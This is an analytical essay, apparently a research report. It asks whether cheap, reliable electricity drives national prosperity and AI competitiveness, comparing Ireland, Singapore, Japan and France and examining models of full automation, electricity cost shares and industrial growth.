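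Developers had come to Ireland despite high power prices, but the boom slowed because the grid lacked capacity where they wanted to build. Concerned about blackouts, the grid operator stopped approving new data centres around Dublin until 2028. New rules require the operator to consider whether a site is in a crowded part of the grid. A new data centre must also provide enough generation or storage to match its maximum demand, and add renewable supply.

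Ireland has earned a great deal from technology companies, and most of it did not depend on hosting their servers. It collected about €28 billion in corporate tax in 2024, not counting a one-off payment from Apple, and a handful of American multinationals paid much of it. They report profits in Ireland for tax reasons and employ many people in offices there. Hosting data centres may make these companies a little less likely to leave, but Apple is one of the biggest taxpayers despite having no large data centre there.

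Singapore generates around 95 percent of its electricity from imported gas and has no room for large solar farms. In 2019, when data centres used about 7 percent of its power, it stopped approving new ones, and it has allowed only a few since 2022. Developers built in Johor instead, across the border in Malaysia, where land and power are cheaper. Despite losing these data centres, Singapore has remained one of the richest countries in the world through finance, trade, chips and pharmaceuticals.

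Johor's success also depends on access to advanced chips. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for American companies. Kok and colleagues report that banks have put on hold a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a site in Malaysia that would provide computing to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

Japan shows which industries a country loses when power becomes expensive. It produced about 1.2 million tonnes of aluminium in 1977, using a lot of electricity generated from imported oil. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, companies closed nearly all the smelters within a decade and imported the metal instead. Japanese manufacturers of cars, electronics and machinery had some of their best years during the same decade. Japan is still one of the largest makers of industrial robots, which an automated economy would rely on.

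A second shock came after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, when Japan shut down all its reactors. By 2014 its industrial power price had risen by more than a third. Japan's economy had already been sluggish for twenty years and has remained so, so the shutdown can't explain much of its relative decline.

The government now wants more power for AI. Its latest energy strategy drops the aim of relying less on nuclear energy and calls for restarting idle reactors. McGeady and Riess cite an IEA estimate that data centres' electricity use, now under 20 terawatt-hours, could rise by 80 percent by 2030. Some companies plan to build data centres near existing nuclear plants. Idle reactors are unusual because they can supply a lot of power without new construction, though local opposition and safety reviews can delay a restart for years.

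### France offers its surplus to investors

France generated 68 percent of its electricity from nuclear energy in 2024 and exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. In February 2025 it unveiled plans for €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. The main attractions were reliable power, stable prices and faster permits. President Macron contrasted this with American drilling, saying "plug, baby, plug". The British company Fluidstack plans a 1-gigawatt site, and an Emirati-backed project would also have 1 gigawatt.

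A 1-gigawatt data centre running at 70 percent of capacity uses about 6 terawatt-hours a year, so France's annual surplus equals the yearly use of nearly fifteen of them. Much of that surplus comes in mild weather, when French homes need little heating, but data centres also need power on cold January evenings. Neighbouring countries also rely on importing this surplus.

The surplus isn't free to France either, since exporting it earned roughly €5 billion in 2024. If a data centre pays about what foreign buyers paid, France gains only the construction work, jobs and tax that come with it. The main attraction for an AI company is that the power plants already exist, so it might start years sooner than in Dublin or Virginia. McGeady and Riess conclude that France probably needs the power to compete with the United States and China, but that it also needs chips and a livelier technology industry.

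For most of the 2010s, mid-sized French firms paid much less for electricity than German ones, yet manufacturing makes up about 10 percent of the French economy and almost 20 percent of Germany's. German factories had better suppliers, apprenticeships and export networks. The comparison is less clear for the heaviest electricity users, because Germany exempts them from much of the cost.

### What these cases can prove

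These nine countries differ in oil, tax law, education, neighbours and much else, so comparing them can't show how much cheap power adds to a country's income. Those differences could hide even a large effect. If cheap electricity raised incomes by 10 percent, Paraguay would still be poor and Singapore would still be rich. The choice of examples also affects the impression they give. Choosing Quebec, which has cheap hydropower and a large aluminium industry, or Pakistan, which is poor and has expensive power, could have made the claim look stronger.

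However, a single case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Paraguay shows that cheap power is not enough to make a country rich, and China in 2026 shows that abundant power is not enough for a lead in computing. Ireland and Singapore show that a country can have high incomes and attract data centres without cheap power.

But none of the nine cases shows a country doing well without a reliable supply. Singapore's power is expensive but almost never fails, and in Ireland, data centres stopped spreading around Dublin when the grid ran out of capacity. So the cases cast more doubt on the importance of low prices than on that of available power.

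## Would electricity matter more if machines did most of the work?

Electricity is a small share of most costs today, partly because wages, including those paid by suppliers, are a large share. In his 2025 essay, Altman imagined an economy in which that changes. People build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Once machines build the data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, presumably because machines get much cheaper when nobody in their supply chain is paid a wage and the remaining costs are mainly energy, materials and land. But he also predicts that both intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

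Machines don't yet do most of the work in any economy, so the evidence for and against the argument is theory, model output and speculation. It deserves less weight than the measured effects of power prices on existing factories and data centres.

### What happens to costs when wages disappear

Suppose a product costs $100 to make in the United States. An hour of factory work accounts for $40, electricity for $1.20, and materials, parts and equipment for the rest. If a humanoid robot does the hour's work for $2.05, including 5 cents of electricity, the cost falls to $62.05. Electricity's share rises from 1.2 percent to only 2 percent, because most of the remaining cost is still the wages and profits of suppliers.

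Electricity's share of the cost rises much more if the suppliers automate too. If everything except electricity becomes ten times cheaper, the product costs $7.33 and electricity makes up 17 percent of that. Doubling the power price would still add only $1.25, but this would now raise the cost by 17 percent. A manufacturer competing on price with a foreign rival would notice the increase, even if customers hardly did.

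The same calculation for chips and robots gives the strongest case that cheap power will decide where machines work. The table compares the cost of an hour of machine work when power is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and when it is 5 cents.

| Machine | Extra cost today | Extra cost if everything but electricity is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 12% | 89% |
| Blackwell chip, full load | 19% | 120% |
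| Welding robot | 14% | 100% |
| Humanoid robot | 4% | 39% |

An owner can ignore most of the differences in the first column, but not those in the second. If machines became this cheap and electricity did not, a data centre in a country with expensive power would struggle to sell ordinary computing abroad.

However, the remaining cost would include energy used throughout the supply chain, and a country's power price affects only the stages that take place there. A robot in a German factory may contain aluminium from Norway and chips from Taiwan. German electricity prices affect the cost of running the robot but not the cost of making those parts. Electricity could therefore become a large share of costs worldwide while local electricity remained a smaller share of any one factory's costs.

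### Income and wages after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every job. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do any human work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

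Some work is what Restrepo calls a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its price soars. His examples include growing food, producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy expands. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, they would hold back everything else, so firms eventually use computers for all of it. When all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

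output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

where A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Suppose the economy has 100 units of compute, and replacing every worker would take 50 more. Workers then earn a third of all income. If compute grows to 950 units, their share falls to 5 percent, even though their wages stay the same. Nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, and nearly all the income goes to the owners of compute.

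Restrepo's model contains no electricity price and no countries. For physical work, he treats "compute" as a bundle of computing and energy. He lists energy production as a possible bottleneck, but he means the work of producing energy, which machines would take over. He proves that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI, but acknowledges that the proof fails if some other resource is scarce, because people working without AI would have to compete with machines for it. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

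In the model, almost all national income therefore goes to compute, but the model doesn't divide that income between chips, electricity and profit. Whether cheap power matters depends on that division. The model also assumes limitless compute without accounting for the energy needed to run it. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computing could eventually grow from 10²¹ to 10⁵⁴ operations a second. At an H100's efficiency, the entire output of the Sun could power only about 10³⁹. His results don't require compute to come near 10⁵⁴, but energy would limit growth at some point.

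Computers may also never be able to do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to the theory. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills a small child has, such as picking up a toy, are often harder for machines than chess or algebra. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people keep working however much compute there is. If compute is limited, people may also keep doing tasks that machines could do only with a great deal of it. In either case, wages would remain part of the cost of many products, and electricity's share would rise less.

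### How quickly could electricity's share rise?

The examples so far assume that firms use the same amount of electricity whatever it costs relative to other things. In practice they would economise. If electricity becomes ten times as expensive relative to other inputs and the elasticity of substitution is σ, firms use 10^σ times less of it for each unit of the others. They pay ten times as much for each kilowatt-hour, so spending on electricity relative to everything else changes by a factor of 10^(1−σ). In general,

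new spending ratio = old spending ratio × (rise in electricity's relative price)^(1−σ)

If electricity starts at 5 percent of cost, the ratio of electricity to other costs is 5 to 95, or 0.053. The table shows electricity's share of cost after other inputs become ten or a hundred times cheaper relative to it.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
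| 0 (no substitution) | 34% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 34% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

At an elasticity of 1, firms cut their use of electricity just enough to keep its share constant. Above 1, its share falls because firms substitute cheap machines for expensive power. For example, a data centre owner might buy twice as many chips and run them slowly, since chips do more work per kilowatt-hour at lower speeds.

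Von Graevenitz and Rottner estimate that the price elasticity of electricity demand in German factories is −0.4 to −0.6. When an input is a small share of cost and output hardly changes, the size of this elasticity is close to the elasticity of substitution. This suggests an elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.5, which corresponds to a share of 14 percent in the table. Some of those factories only replaced grid power with their own, which points to a lower value. But the estimate reflects changes within about a year, and engineers can redesign much more in twenty, which points to a higher value in the long run.

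Altman's prediction holds only if electricity's share of cost approaches 100 percent. If firms could not substitute other inputs for electricity, its share would reach 90 percent once everything else became about 170 times cheaper relative to it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, everything else would have to become about 29,000 times cheaper. So electricity could easily become several times more important as a cost without coming close to being the only cost that matters.

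### Machines also need less energy for each task

If the electricity needed for a task falls as fast as the task's other costs, electricity's share of the total cost doesn't change. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Much of this came from software, which doesn't reduce electricity's share, because halving a program's calculations halves both the chip time and the electricity it needs. More efficient chips do reduce it. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an improvement of about 30 percent a year in the energy efficiency of leading AI chips. After ten years at that pace, chips would do almost 14 times as much work per kilowatt-hour, enough to keep electricity's share from rising even if all other costs fell tenfold.

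Total electricity use could still rise, because people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. *Photons = Tokens* compares AI to James Watt's steam engine, which used less coal for each job and so made steam worth using for many more. The IEA estimates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now. But making a video or having an AI agent work through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Efficiency gains are therefore a good reason to doubt that the price of electricity will dominate costs, but they may not reduce how much electricity countries need.

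### Forecasts of total demand

In its main projection, the IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. It also modelled faster growth across the whole economy from AI, which would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. The increase is small because most of the extra growth would come from office-based services in rich countries, and these services need little energy for each extra dollar of output. The IEA adds that wider use of AI could save about 3 percent of the energy that consumers and businesses use, which might cancel out most of the increase. Its model includes ordinary productivity gains from AI, but not robots that build more robots.

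Kim and colleagues looked further ahead using GCAM, a large computer model of energy, land and the economy. In their main American scenario, AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity that year. The scenario holds energy per calculation fixed, so AI computing only doubles between 2030 and 2050. An automated economy would surely need far more computing than that.

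The scenarios are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. When Kim and colleagues varied how strongly demand responds to the price of AI computing, electricity use changed by no more than 5 percent. When they varied how strongly demand responds to national income, electricity use in 2050 ranged from 56 percent below the main scenario to 146 percent above it, or roughly from 370 to 2,000 terawatt-hours. The researchers assumed these responses rather than measuring them. If the assumptions are right, reverse causation, in which income drives energy use, will complicate future charts of energy and income as well.

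When Kim and colleagues assumed that chips would improve quickly, AI's projected electricity use fell to levels they considered implausibly low. When they assumed slower progress, growth in demand eventually outweighed the electricity saved by better chips. Power could therefore become a serious limit on computing decades earlier or later, depending on how long chips keep improving.

### Robots could build power plants too

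Electricity can come to dominate costs only if it gets cheaper more slowly than machines do. But solar farms are also machines, and building them accounts for nearly all the cost of solar power. If robots made panels and batteries ten times cheaper, solar power would cost about a tenth as much. Electricity would then get cheaper along with chips and robots, and its share of costs would stay roughly the same.

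In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase Altman used about intelligence in his essay. Nuclear fuel did turn out to be cheap, but reactors and power lines did not, so the price of electricity stayed far above the cost of the fuel. For the same reason, the price of AI could stay well above the cost of its electricity unless chips and data centres become very cheap.

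*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly an economy of machines could reproduce itself. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used 2017 government tables showing what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computers replaced all workers and that there was no other new technology. He calculated that output could double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half.

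Energy is the slowest part of an automated economy to reproduce itself. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 units a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than that allows, however cheap everything else is. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* makes a fuller calculation that includes all the equipment each industry needs. With today's mix of fuels, energy industries take only slightly longer to reproduce themselves than makers of machine tools. If the economy ran entirely on solar electricity, power generation would take 1.6 years, about twenty times as long as machine tools.

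In the same model, making all energy free would shorten the economy's fastest possible doubling time from about 7 months to 5.5, while an all-solar economy would take 17 months to double. Energy therefore matters a good deal, but even with free energy, the need to build machine tools and steel mills would still limit growth. Small differences in growth compound quickly at these speeds, so after two years an economy with free energy would be about twice as large as one without it. This is a stronger argument for cheap energy than any of the cost shares, though no country has free energy and real gaps between countries would have smaller effects.

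Binder then asked how good solar power could become. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because manufacturers make them sturdy enough to last 25 years. He designed a system of thin panels, batteries and power lines that would last only one year but generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. With factories and delays included, its capacity could double every ten days to a month. This estimate is much more speculative than his estimates for existing technology. It depends on solar cells that companies don't yet make at scale, and on robots that install enormous areas of them without waiting for permits.

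Binder's figures describe how fast an economy could grow under ideal conditions. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but is little help in judging how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculations leave out voters, planning laws and wars.

### What might run short before electricity

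Chips are the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, one commenter argued that factories for advanced chips are so complex and slow to build that they would limit growth first. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's equipment to hold it back for long, and that makers could compensate for long delays by building more plants at once. His figures support him on cost, since output would still double in just over two years even if robots cost ten times as much and computers had to do ten times as much work to replace each person. But spending more can't always shorten a supply chain, as China's shortage of chips in 2026 shows.

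Minerals seem a less serious problem, at least at first. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so manufacturers can afford to pay much more for ore. Oil is the exception, because building enough factories and machines to make the economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Binder's one-year solar panels would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium once world energy supply had grown about fivefold, although iodine can come from seawater and other designs may not need caesium.

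*GATE* (2025) models how investment in AI could automate the economy, but it doesn't fully include such limits. The paper names electricity as one important omission and adds that chip factories and other infrastructure could limit compute just as much. Its growth forecasts are therefore no evidence of whether energy will be a problem.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows that when automation makes other goods cheap, a scarce resource becomes more valuable only if people end up spending less in total on the automated goods. Suppose a country spends $1,000 on them and their price falls by 90 percent. If people buy five times as many, they spend $500 and have $500 more to bid for land or other scarce things. If they buy twenty times as many, they spend $2,000 and have less left for everything else. Cheaper machine-made goods therefore don't guarantee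 that the owners of the remaining scarce resources get rich.

Song's scarce good is something people enjoy directly, such as a good location, so this result fits land better than electricity. A second result is closer to the case of electricity. The owner of a fixed stock of chips can lose almost all the income from it if technology makes each chip so productive that users no longer need the whole stock. But if the economy has a hard limit on computing and users keep reaching it, whoever controls the resource that sets the limit keeps earning. By the same reasoning, a country with spare grid capacity would earn a premium while other countries were short of capacity, and lose that premium once they caught up.

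### When profits keep the price above the cost of power

Altman's prediction also requires competition among the owners of chips and models. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that a model uses between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours to write each token. Even at the higher figure, a million tokens take 2 kilowatt-hours, which cost 17 cents at the average American industrial price. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens written by GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025. The difference covers chips, research, staff and profit.

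Competition may not close such gaps quickly. *Position*, which described the token trade as an export business, reports that listed prices in April 2026 differed by a factor of 3 to 30 between groups of vendors. Better models justify some of that difference, and the cost of switching suppliers helps preserve the rest. Song also notes that companies with market power can keep prices high even if their costs fall to almost nothing.

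A shortage of chips could have an even larger effect. Binder's series uses an estimate that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would match a human brain, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. On that estimate, one H100 could do the thinking of nearly four people. If those people each cost $30 an hour, an employer would pay up to $112 an hour for the chip, and even expensive electricity would be 0.2 percent of that. So if AGI arrived while chips were scarce, electricity's share of the price could fall sharply at first, and rise only once factories had made enough chips to push rents down. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, when compute is the limit, each unit of it is most valuable at the beginning.

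In *Category Errors In the Analysis of the Economics of AI*, Pirrong (2026) criticizes people who expect AI to be nearly free. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but every use of an AI model takes power, water and chips, and he expects these to get more expensive as demand for them grows. This supports the idea that scarce resources will still set a minimum price for AI. But he treats chips as at least as important as electricity, and his argument probably applies better to the next few years than to an economy in which machines can make more chips.

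### Which countries would gain by 2035?

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Powering Growth in the New Economy* (2026) draws on strategists and business contacts who considered competitiveness in the narrow and the broad sense. It builds four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether existing fossil-fuel systems remain reliable and whether most countries can get clean energy technology. The table shows who does best in each scenario.

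| Scenario | Conditions | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Growth | Reliable fossil fuels, clean technology widely available | Countries and firms that run both systems efficiently |
| Fragmented Advantage | Reliable fossil fuels, clean technology restricted | Members of rich trading blocs, and well-governed countries with minerals |
| Clean Pivot | Unreliable fossil fuels, clean technology widely available | Countries with good grids, cheap finance, skilled workers and capable governments |
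| Efficiency Imperative | Unreliable fossil fuels, clean technology restricted | Countries with secure energy |

Energy supply alone decides the outcome most clearly in the last scenario, where shortages lead to rationing and recession. In the Clean Pivot scenario, almost any country can buy solar panels, but only some have the grids and institutions to get cheap, reliable power from them. These scenarios are meant to help companies plan. They have no probabilities attached, and none includes full automation.

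The World Economic Forum also reports a survey in which business leaders in 73 of 118 countries ranked high energy and commodity costs among the three main barriers to growth. That was more countries than for any other barrier, but the category includes oil, metals and food as well as electricity. A shortage of skilled workers was close behind, at about 62 countries.

### Which countries would gain from an industrial explosion?

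If machines began to reproduce themselves, building power plants quickly would matter more than starting with cheap electricity. In Binder's model, American electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. The first doubling would require about 1,000 terawatt-hours of new output a year, which is ten times what the United States added in 2025 and twice what China added. A country that needed five years to connect a new factory would also lose far more than it does now. An economy that starts five years after its rival is 14 percent smaller if both grow at 3 percent a year, and 97 percent smaller if both double every year.

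These figures favour China, which adds power faster than any other country, and other places willing to burn their plentiful coal or gas. Binder, however, thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, because it needs no large workforce and many countries have enough raw materials. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. On this view, permission to build matters more than any natural advantage in energy.

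In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, also argued that AI and robots could let industry expand itself. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with the philosopher William MacAskill, Davidson describes three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots on their own, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. Electricity would probably matter more after the first phase. While AI directs people, countries with many workers and factories have the advantage, but energy and materials become more important once robots no longer need human workers. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to build industry.

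In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he labels speculative, Davidson goes further and argues that a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one if machines can turn output into more workers. In his formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country starts twice as large as another and initially grows at 10 percent a year while the other grows at 5 percent. Because both rates rise as the economies grow, the first country is three times as large as the second after five years and six times as large after eight.

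But smaller countries that trade with one another can grow like one large economy, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a comparable rise could take the American share to about 70 percent. He thinks the best objection is that other countries can copy what the leader invents, and that the leader would need a large, coordinated effort to stop them.

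He also expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States, even if American companies lead in AI. American AI systems would be more useful where there are factories and workers to direct. For example, they could teach a German company to make robots with the machines it already has, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. The German company could keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for its business. Electricity is expensive in Germany, so this scenario suggests that existing factories may attract robots more strongly than cheap electricity does in the first years of automation.

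The host country could also gain more than it does from today's data centres. If electricity rose from 3% to a third of what customers spend on AI, much more of that spending would reach the country that supplies the power. But the country would profit only if the power sold for more than it cost to produce. A state that owned its dams, as Norway does, could keep the difference, while a country whose foreign-owned solar farms competed with thousands of others would keep little.

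In the very long run, sunny land might matter more than today's power plants. Binder's figures imply that covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or roughly 40 megawatts per square kilometre. That is more than 300 times the energy people use now. Singapore would get about 30 gigawatts from covering all its land, only four or five times the electricity it generates today. An economy that doubled every year would need that much within three years. A small country like Singapore would then have to buy energy or computing from places with more room, as it already buys its gas. Australia could supply the whole world's present energy use from about 6 percent of its land. Davidson also considers solar power in space, where a country could make a temporary lead permanent by capturing much of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.
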